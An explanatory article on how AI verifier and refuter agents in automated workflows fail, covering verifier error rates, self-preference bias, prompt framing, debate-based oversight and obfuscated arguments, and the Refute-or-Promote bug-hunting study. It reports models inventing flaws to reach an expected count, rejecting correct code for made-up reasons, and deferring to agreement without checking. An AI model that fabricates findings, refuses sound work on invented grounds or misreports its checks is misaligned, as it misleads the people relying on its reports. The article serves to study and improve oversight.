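Usage limits can cause many failures at once. In an interactive session, a run now normally pauses when a subscriber reaches the limit and continues after the limit resets. It does this at most twice, and only if the reset is less than 24 hours away. In an automated session, the affected sub-agents fail. An overnight audit of 200 files that reaches the limit after 150 could leave the other 50 unread.

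Suppose 6 of 200 readers fail and the others find nine problems. If the script discards the `null` values, as Anthropic's sample script does, the final report lists the nine problems without showing that any readers failed. Discarding the values also removes the simplest way to identify the missing files, because the position of each answer no longer shows which file it belongs to.

At 97% coverage, the missing files may not be typical of the rest. Long, complicated files are probably more likely to stall a sub-agent, and code that deals with attacks may be more likely to trigger a safeguard. In a security audit, these could be the files that matter most.

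A sub-agent can also return an answer after doing only part of its work. An empty list of problems looks the same whether the sub-agent read the whole file or half of it. Anthropic's small orchestrator flags some of these cases. It limits each sub-agent to 15 turns and notes in the result if the sub-agent used them all without finishing. It also adds a warning when the model's response is cut short.

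Checks that fail to finish need their own category. Anthropic's research workflow labels a claim "unverified" when its verifiers fail, so that the claim doesn't count as refuted. Suppose a script has no such category, and one of three verifiers confirms a claim while the other two hit a rate limit. If the script requires two confirmations, it will discard the claim even though no verifier found anything wrong with it. If it counts only rejections, it will accept the claim after a single check.

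If a reader finds three problems and the refuter then fails, the permission-check script in the previous section lists the file as unchecked but drops the three problems. A better script would keep the reader's findings and mark them as unverified. It could also retry missing items with fresh sub-agents before writing the report. Loops also need to account for failures, because a round in which every sub-agent fails finds nothing new and could end the search too early.

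A careful script should report:

- the number of items in the plan, compared with a count from an ordinary command such as a directory listing
- the name of every item that no sub-agent finished, with the reason if known
- any answer from a sub-agent that reached a limit before finishing
- the number of completed checks for each claim, with unverified claims separate from refuted ones

For the audit above, the report might then begin: "Of 200 files, 188 read and checked, 6 read but not checked, 6 not read."

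## How checking agents judge a result

A count of completed checks means little unless the checks are reliable. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, AI verifiers confirmed false findings far more often than they rejected true ones. The harm this does depends on how many findings were false to begin with.

### What a verifier receives

The script determines what each verifier sees. Suppose a reader reports that line 88 of `orders.py` cancels an order without a permission check. The script could pass on only this claim. It could add evidence, such as the code around line 88 and a list of the files the reader opened. Or it could include the reader's full reasoning about why no other file contains the check.

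A verifier that gets only the claim has to search the code itself, which uses more tokens and may miss something the reader found. Giving it the reader's evidence shortens the search, but it may then look only where the evidence points. Giving it the reader's full reasoning can reveal a faulty step, but also gives it an argument for agreeing.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a bug-finding system that mixes these inputs. At one stage, one critic gets a synthesis of all the earlier work, another a selective summary, and another only the claim. Agarwal gives more weight to a critic that starts without context and reaches a different conclusion than to agreement among informed critics. This is plausible, but Agarwal never ran the system with a stage removed, so it isn't clear how much the mixture contributes.

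*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) put sample verdicts in an AI judge's prompt for it to imitate. When most were acceptances, the judge accepted 83 to 86% of answers, 20 to 30 points above the human rate. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate was close to the human rate. A prompt with sample verdicts should therefore contain at least as many rejections as acceptances.

### What a verifier returns

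The verifiers in the OrbitCart fact-check had to choose one of three fixed verdicts, which a script can count, and quote the lines they relied on. If a verifier rejects the report about `orders.py`, it should quote the permission check it found and give the file and line. Anyone can then open the file and see whether the line exists and does what the verifier says. A real quotation may still not support the verdict, but checking that means reading two lines, which takes much less time than repeating the search. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its code-reviewing product, suggests a similar rule, that claims about what code does need a file and line, "not an inference from naming". Such an inference can be wrong because a function called `checkAccess` might only write to a log.

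Labels that rest on the verifier's opinion are less informative. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted errors in code and documents and had models from other companies review them. The reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but they also gave those labels to 55% of the findings that matched no planted error.

Numerical scores have a similar weakness. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models graded one another's answers to medical questions. The model that usually came last still received about two-thirds of the available points, so its average answer would have passed a 60% threshold. Anthropic considers comparing two answers more reliable than scoring them, but the verdict depends partly on the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges,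 MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A script can run each comparison in both orders and accept only a consistent winner, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

### Two error rates

Let *p* be the share of findings sent to the verifier that are true. Let *s* be the chance that the verifier passes a true finding, and *f* the chance that it passes a false one. Its two error rates are then *f* and 1 − *s*, the chance that it rejects a true finding.

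Out of *N* findings, *pN* are true, and *psN* of these pass. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are false, and (1 − *p*)*fN* of these pass. The share of surviving findings that are true is therefore:

```
        ps
------------------
 ps + (1 − p) f
```

Suppose readers report 1,000 problems, 200 of them real, and the verifier passes 96% of the real ones. Then *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.96.

| | *f* = 0.75 | *f* = 0.10 |
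|---|---|---|
| True findings that pass | 192 | 192 |
| False findings that pass | 600 | 80 |
| All findings that pass | 792 | 272 |
| Share of these that are true | 24% | 71% |

At *f* = 0.75, the workflow runs 1,000 checks and raises the share of true findings from 20% to only 24%. Even a verifier that never rejected a true finding would raise it to just 25%. The improvement depends on *s*/*f*, because the check multiplies the ratio of true to false findings by that amount. The ratio is 0.25 before the check. In the first case, *s*/*f* is 1.28, which raises the ratio to 0.32. In the second, *s*/*f* is 9.6, which raises it to 2.4.

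The formula covers only the findings that readers report, not the bugs they miss.

### How often verifiers are wrong

An *f* of 0.75 is realistic for some tasks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 faulty Python programs by students. They had 14 models write feedback on each program and then judge whether every piece of feedback, including the other models', was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the AI judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

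Overall accuracy hides this problem. On this data, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most bad feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of good feedback (83.8%). With *p* = 0.2, these rates would raise the share of true findings to only 31%. The judges also left about 9.7% of items without a usable verdict, because fields were missing or didn't match the feedback. In about a fifth of the invalid items, the feedback referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Requiring a quotation should expose many of these cases.

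These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But better models' answers are also harder to check, because their mistakes are less obvious. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made visible slips, while the stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

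The same verifier had an *f* of 0.32 in one case and 0.83 in the other. If a team measures its verifier on an old model's mistakes and then upgrades the model that produces the findings, it may overestimate how many mistakes the verifier still catches.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) subtracted *p* from the formula above to measure how much a check adds. Across 37 models and nine tasks, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. In dynamic workflows, the reader and the verifier are the same model by default, so checks may add less than they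 would with a verifier from another family.

### Reviewing in a fresh context

A workflow can give the verifier a separate context even when it uses the same model as the agent that produced the result. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by having models write software fixes and rate their correctness. A working fix scored higher than a broken one about 99% of the time when the model rated it in a fresh context, 92% in the turn after writing it, and 89% in the same response. Outside a fresh context, ratings rose mainly for broken fixes. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from where the code appears in the conversation. A verifier in a workflow avoids this because it receives the result in a new prompt.

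It is less clear that a fresh context helps a reviewer find errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

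| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, without the request | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh session without the request clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported that lead as significant (p = 0.008), and Agarwal cites this figure to support fresh-context review, but it came from only the first of three runs. Song later corrected the paper, narrowing the claim and excluding one run whose records might not be genuine model output.

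Song's result may differ from Khullar and colleagues' because Song planted the errors in separate sessions. The original session was therefore reviewing mistakes it hadn't made, and Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when a model judged work it hadn't just produced. Song's comparison is also harder to interpret because the fresh sessions mostly wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions in Korean, while the program that scored the reviews looked for Korean keywords.

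The fresh session that saw the original request is the most like an ordinary workflow verifier. It did somewhat worse than the fresh session that didn't see the request, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). In the follow-up experiment with other companies' models, Song found that withholding the request changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. These results are weak evidence for hiding the request, and a verifier sometimes needs it. If the user asked for prices in cents, a verifier that hasn't seen the request can't tell that a price in euros is wrong.

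### Whether models favour their own answers

To measure preferences that a fresh context can't remove, Ansari and colleagues tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

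Removing the grading criteria left the effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Showing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding who wrote an answer offers little protection. The models may be responding to a familiar style, or they may use the same idea of a good answer when writing and when judging.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may be guessing when it chooses its own wrong answer. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. In many cases, judges chose the replacement nearly as often as their own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The models were older than those in the medical study, and some larger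 ones still showed a substantial bias. On one general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

Guessing could also explain part of the medical result. The Qwen models' answers usually ranked near the bottom, so a random ranking would move them up. But guessing can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5. The other judges ranked its answers near the top, so a random ranking would move them down, yet Claude Opus 5 ranked them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did.

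Neither study shows how often self-preference makes a verifier confirm a false finding. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the medical answers, so Ansari and colleagues could compare judges only with one another. Ranking answers is also a different task from deciding whether a single claim is true. When the judges scored answers from 0 to 5, Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers 0.02 points more than the other judges did, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave its own 0.09 points less. These differences also depend on how strict each judge is in general, so they don't rule out self-preference.

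Using another company's model as the verifier is a possible remedy, but it introduces new mistakes. In Song's follow-up, about 9% of these reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. The most common error of this kind was flagging a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

### Figures from code review in use

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a product that checks pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a verification step filters out false alarms before the findings reach the engineer. Anthropic had been using it on nearly all its own pull requests.

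The system reported problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25.

Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. This can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in the experiments, because it estimates the share of surviving findings that are false, whereas *f* is the share of false findings that survive. Suppose 99% of surviving findings are true and *s* is 0.96. If only 20% of the findings were true before verification, the verifier would let through about 1 in 400 false findings. If 90% were already true, it would let through about 1 in 11. The published figure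 could therefore come from an excellent verifier or from an average one that receives mostly true findings.

The figure may also understate the number of false findings, because an engineer has to notice that a finding is wrong and then mark it. Someone who receives a plausible but false warning might add a harmless safeguard and move on. The announcement doesn't explain how engineers marked findings or how many they examined. In the current product, they can click a thumbs-down button if a finding was "wrong or noisy", so a correct but trivial comment can get the same mark as a false one.

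Engineers never see the true findings that the verification step discarded or the bugs that no agent noticed, so their marks can't be used to estimate *s* or how many bugs the system misses. To estimate these, Anthropic could plant known bugs or have experts examine a sample of the discarded findings. The rise in substantive comments doesn't show how many of those comments were right or worth the engineers' time.

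### When checking is easier than producing

Verification is most attractive when checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes between computational and factual forms of this advantage. In the computational form, solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. An example of the factual form is that recognising a name in a list is usually easier than recalling it.

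The evidence partly supports this. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. But models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the nine tasks, so checking may not help much even when a task is easy to check.

The advantage also shrinks if the verifier has to solve the problem again. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, their own answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. On very hard problems, or when the answers came from strong models, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results only slightly more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

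Omissions are especially hard to check because the checker has no particular line to examine. In Song's experiment, the fresh sessions that were not given the request found 48% of factual errors and 37% of internal contradictions, but only 19% of missing elements and 13% of errors that depended on where the code or text would be used.

A security audit includes both easy and hard checks. To reject the report about `orders.py`, a verifier needs to find only one permission check that covers line 88. To confirm the report, it has to search every place such a check could be and find none, which may take as much work as the original search. If a reader reports no problems in a file, a verifier can confirm this only by reading the whole file again.

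A script can sometimes make checking easier by asking for a finding that the verifier can test. For example, the reading agent could supply a web request that would cancel someone else's order, instead of a statement that a permission check is missing. The verifier can then send the request to a test copy of the service and see whether the order is cancelled.

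## Agents told to prove a result wrong

A verifier can stop once it finds evidence that supports a report, but a refuter has to keep looking for evidence that would disprove it. For the report about `orders.py`, the refuter has to go on to check the files that call this code instead of confirming the report after reading the lines around line 88.

One reason to ask agents to refute a result is that a single flaw can show it is wrong, while no amount of support can show it is right. A proof with forty sound steps and one false step fails. The other reason is that models tend to agree with the answers they check. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI verifiers, finds the same general tendency.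 It also describes an exception, a model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones, and telling that model to be more sceptical would make it worse.

### What the instruction changes

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests an agent called BLACK-SWAN that checks each proposed action before taking it. One version looks for ways the action could be wrong, and another identifies what must be true for it to be right. The agent either writes down its conjectures before testing them or forms them as it goes.

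Asking how the action could be wrong raised the share of completed tasks by 5.6 percentage points when the agent wrote its suspicions down first, but by only 0.1 points when it didn't. A prompt that only says "assume this is wrong" may achieve little. Written suspicions probably help because they give the agent specific things to look up. BLACK-SWAN consulted new information 0.76 times per check on tasks it completed, compared with 0.33 for a rival agent.

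*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how verifiers accept flawed proofs. Some repeat the faulty step and declare it valid. Others detect a gap, fill it with their own argument and credit the proof with it. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair needs substantive changes.

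The strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", tells the model to presume that a proof is incorrect and to reject it if there is any doubt. With this prompt, a mid-sized open model identified 108 of 140 errors. Twelve prompts with different approaches, such as hunting for false lemmas or checking each "therefore", together caught all but a few. Several refuters with different instructions may therefore find more errors than several with the same one. But these prompts also made the model reject correct proofs, 37.3% of them in the worst case.

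Strict instructions don't always do this much harm. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ten models judged answers that came with persuasive explanations. An instruction to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and they still accepted 11% more correct answers than when they saw no explanation. The effect varied by model, so a team has to test the instruction on the model it uses.

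### Invented flaws

A refuter told to expect a flaw may make one up. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with known language errors. Telling the models that a passage contained errors, instead of asking whether it did, changed the number they reported only slightly, but telling them how many to expect had a much larger effect. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the GPT and Claude models reported exactly that false total in 93 to 100% of cases, while the two Gemini models never did. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one and invented five more to reach the six it had been told to expect. A refuter's prompt therefore shouldn't ask for a minimum number of problems, such as "at least three".

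Telling an agent which kind of flaw to look for is also risky. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model prompted to look for omissions caught 11 percentage points more of them, but its false alarm rate on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and it got worse at spotting contradictions.

Invented flaws are especially harmful when another agent acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, citing a theorem that didn't apply. In response, the agent that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7.

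In code review, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs for made-up reasons, such as slowness when nobody had asked for speed. Asking for an explanation and a fix made this worse. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with 60.7% in the original study. Many of the programs they rejected were in fact faulty. With corrected labels, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. However, 93.1% of their fixes for faulty programs passed the tests.

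Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed the same thing in mathematics. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, they reviewed models' rejections of proofs that human graders had marked correct. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5, 9 pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 to a minor one, and only 2 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Published rates of false rejection may therefore overstate how often strong models reject correct work, but a workflow that uses a small model as its refuter to save money is likely to get many invented flaws.

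What a refuter has to argue also depends on the claim. Farrag cites *RTLReviewBench* (2026), in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A model that often rejects correct designs may also accept another agent's bug report too readily. The refuter of a bug report therefore has to argue that the code is fine, while the refuter of a finished program has to argue that it is broken.

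### The argument from debate

The theory behind refutation comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

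Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. Bob asks Alice how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without going through the rest of Alice's count.

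Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge that can do only quick calculations, meaning that its time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent supplies an answer *x* with evidence that *H* can check, the class grows to NP. Adding an opponent gives:

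```
there is an x such that, for every objection y, H(q, x, y) = yes
```

An answer now passes only if it survives every possible objection. With more turns, debate can settle more problems, up to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy and their central claim as something to test.

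Their test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and without this rule the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. In a workflow, a schema that requires an exact file and line for each finding similarly stops an agent from switching to a different claim when its finding is challenged.

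Most workflows use only part of this design. Nobody trains the refuter to win against the agent that produced the result, and that agent usually can't reply. Often there is no separate judge, so the refuter's objection stands even if it is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected that an objection could itself be flawed, so their debates continue after the first objection. A script can imitate this by sending each refutation to another agent, much as Hermes Agent does with new claims its refuters raise.

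### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of the range to pick. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he doesn't know which part to challenge. The debate is about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. Alice still claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into many intervals and says that no interval contains one. Bob knows that at least one interval does, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time. Nearly every interval he might challenge contains no factor, so Alice will probably win.

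This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which also arose in experiments with human debaters. It can occur in a workflow even when every agent is honest. Suppose an agent gives a forty-step argument that a database migration is safe, and the refuter suspects an error but can't find it. The argument passes if the script accepts only objections that name a specific flaw. But if the script rejects every argument the refuter doubts, it will also reject many long arguments that are correct.

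Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what Bob has to do. In prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, which Alice breaks up in turn, until a human can judge what is left.

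Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate is, provided she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and she gains little. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates and can't do that without knowing where the flaw is.

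The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on correct arguments, and the protocol rejects those that are too delicate. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*, for some small number *ρ*. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4. A chain of ten steps that all have to hold has a *ρ* of 10, because ten small risks can add up. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain.

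This is a mathematical result about training, with no experiment, and a July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. It still suggests a better form for a refuter's answer. The refuter could say how likely each step is to hold, rather than only "flaw found" or "no flaw found", and the script could ask the producer for more evidence on the doubtful steps. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest tests as evidence.

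A "no flaw found" verdict also gives little evidence of how hard the refuter looked. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a set of AI tools for economic theory, warns that a verifier that fails to refute a claim hasn't certified it, because a false lemma that both the proposer and the verifier accept would go unnoticed.

### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal's field study from April 2026 is the fullest account of refuters working on real software. Over 31 days, one researcher used AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the official C++ language standard. The study was prompted by a flood of plausible but false bug reports. According to Agarwal, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed their reward programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

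At least three "hunter" agents first search different parts of the code. Each receives different background material, such as past defects or a list of recently edited files, and must explain why its own candidate vulnerability might not be real. The candidates then go through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the refuters see |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the defect is real, and two try to refute it | Only the claim |
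| B | Two agents argue for the defect, and three against | One sees all earlier work, one a selective summary, one only the claim |
| C | A practical test, then refuters challenge the severity rating | The tested candidate |
| D | A critic from another model family reviews it | A short summary and where to start reading |

To survive Stage A, a candidate defect needs a plausible argument in its favour and no refutation based on the code. The advocates are meant to stop refuters from rejecting real defects too easily. A candidate must also pass a practical test before disclosure. The critic in Stage D is meant to catch mistakes that models from one family share. In the campaign on libfuse, a file-system library, the critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved.

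The agents rejected about 135 of some 171 candidate security flaws, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the consolidated protocol, they rejected 25 of 30. The work led to four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws), one of which is still under embargo. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes that received no CVE.

These results show that a pipeline with refuters, run by an expert, can find defects that maintainers accept. They are weaker evidence of how well the refuters work. The kill rate doesn't measure accuracy, since agents that rejected four in five candidates at random would have a similar rate. Agarwal didn't measure how many real defects the refuters rejected or test what each stage contributed. The protocol also changed during the work, and a human chose the targets and could override decisions.

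The stage figures are questionable too, because Agarwal assigned the kills to stages afterwards. Agarwal reports that Stage A killed 63% of candidates and Stage B 42% of the rest, which accounts for about 134 of the 135 kills. That leaves about one for the last two stages, but Agarwal credits the critic in Stage D alone with about five.

### Two unanimous errors

The first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, involved more than 80 agents and took place before the practical test became compulsory. Ten dedicated reviewers, one of them a more capable model acting as arbiter, all agreed that the library had a flaw that would let an attacker learn something from how it responded to altered messages. Another instance with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that were supposed to differ were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. All the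 agents had relied on an assumption that held for the original message but not for altered ones.

The opposite error occurred with lcms2, a colour management library. The refuters unanimously rejected a real flaw because they believed only a 174 MB file could trigger it and saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. The human operator overrode them and had another agent look for a smaller trigger. It found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw became one of the four CVEs.

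The compulsory test protects against false candidates that survive the refuters, but it can't recover real ones that they reject, because those never reach it. A wrong rejection can also affect later searches, because Agarwal's hunters receive lessons from rejected candidates so that they avoid similar ones. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, similarly reports that mistaken critiques from the system's verifier stayed in memory and contaminated later work.

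As a partial remedy, Agarwal suggests that after a unanimous rejection, a new agent that hasn't seen the earlier arguments should try to show that the finding is real. This remedy is untested.

### The price of a veto

Many workflows run several refuters on each finding and drop it if any of them objects. If *k* refuters make independent errors, a true finding survives with probability *s*^*k* and a false one with probability *f*^*k*, where *s* and *f* are again the chances that a single check passes a true finding and a false one. If *s* is 0.9, three refuters leave 73% of the true findings, and five leave 59%.

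The table applies this to 1,000 findings, 200 of them true, and compares vetoes with a majority vote. The two right-hand columns show how many of the 800 false findings pass with a poor refuter (*f* = 0.75) and a better one (*f* = 0.3).

| Rule | True findings that pass | False ones, *f* = 0.75 | False ones, *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refuter | 180 | 600 | 240 |
| Majority of three | 194 | 675 | 173 |
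| Three refuters, any can veto | 146 | 338 | 22 |
| Five refuters, any can veto | 118 | 190 | 2 |

A majority vote strengthens whatever the refuters already tend to do. If each refuter usually passes a false finding, a majority passes it even more often than a single refuter would. Under a veto rule, one refuter who notices the flaw is enough to reject the finding.

The right number of vetoes depends on how bad it is to lose a true finding compared with letting through a false one. With the better refuter, going from one veto to three loses 34 true findings and removes 218 false ones, which is worthwhile unless losing a true finding is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Going from three to five loses another 28 true findings and removes only 20 false ones, so it makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a lost finding.

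Refuters aren't independent in practice, which makes vetoes both less harmful and less useful than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check a proof as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and reject it if any of these seven checks found an error. A single check accepted 91.7% of correct proofs and, by calculation from the published scores, about 34% of flawed ones. Seven independent checks of this kind would accept only 55% of correct proofs and almost no flawed ones, but the procedure accepted 85% and 18%. The comparison is rough because the later checks covered only parts of a proof, but the model evidently judges some proofs the same way each time. Majority voting made almost no difference.

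A rejection rule can also fall between a veto and a majority vote. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to check feedback on student programs, and got the best results by rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected. This kept 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, while a majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Naik and colleagues accept a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks pass it. Both groups chose their thresholds using labelled examples, which a workflow written for a new job usually won't have.

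Strict thresholds also do more damage when a script counts crashed checks as objections. *Viva La Vida* traces one of its verification failures to this combination, in a system that required unanimity. If 5% of checks crash and a result must pass all twelve, 46% of results would be rejected even if no refuter objected.

A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection when it is hard to undo or when other people have to deal with it, as when a false bug report goes to volunteer maintainers. It then makes sense to let a single refuter veto a finding. A false rejection is worse when a missed finding could do serious damage and a person can dismiss a false alarm in minutes. In a security audit, one overlooked way into customer data may outweigh hundreds of false alarms, so the script might require two or three objections to reject a finding, or keep rejected findings in a separate list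 for an engineer to review. The same applies when an easy, decisive test comes next, because the test will remove false findings but can't recover a true one that a refuter has discarded.

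## What happens when agents see each other's work

Most of the verifiers and refuters described so far work in isolation. A script can also let agents read one another's answers, respond and revise. This can correct mistakes, but it also pushes agents towards agreement, even when the answer is wrong. It seems to work best when agents first answer independently, must cite evidence for their objections, and are told which of them is responsible for the whole result.

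In a dynamic workflow, sub-agents exchange work only if the script copies one agent's answer into another's prompt, or if they read files that other agents have written.

### A debate, round by round

The usual form of multi-agent debate has four steps:

1. Several agents answer the same question separately.
2. The program shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one.
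4. After a set number of such rounds, the program takes the most common answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents count the gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reaches a total of 225 by guessing. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round it changes its answer to 595, writing that it agrees with the other agent.

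The agent ends up with the right answer, but this last message doesn't show whether it checked the calculation or simply gave in.

Du and colleagues mostly ran two-round debates between three copies of ChatGPT. On arithmetic, agents that debated were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%, and the lead over voting was within the margin of error. In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do. Du and colleagues noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

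### Debate against a plain vote

These results made debate popular, but later comparisons with voting were less favourable. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could see all the others' answers.

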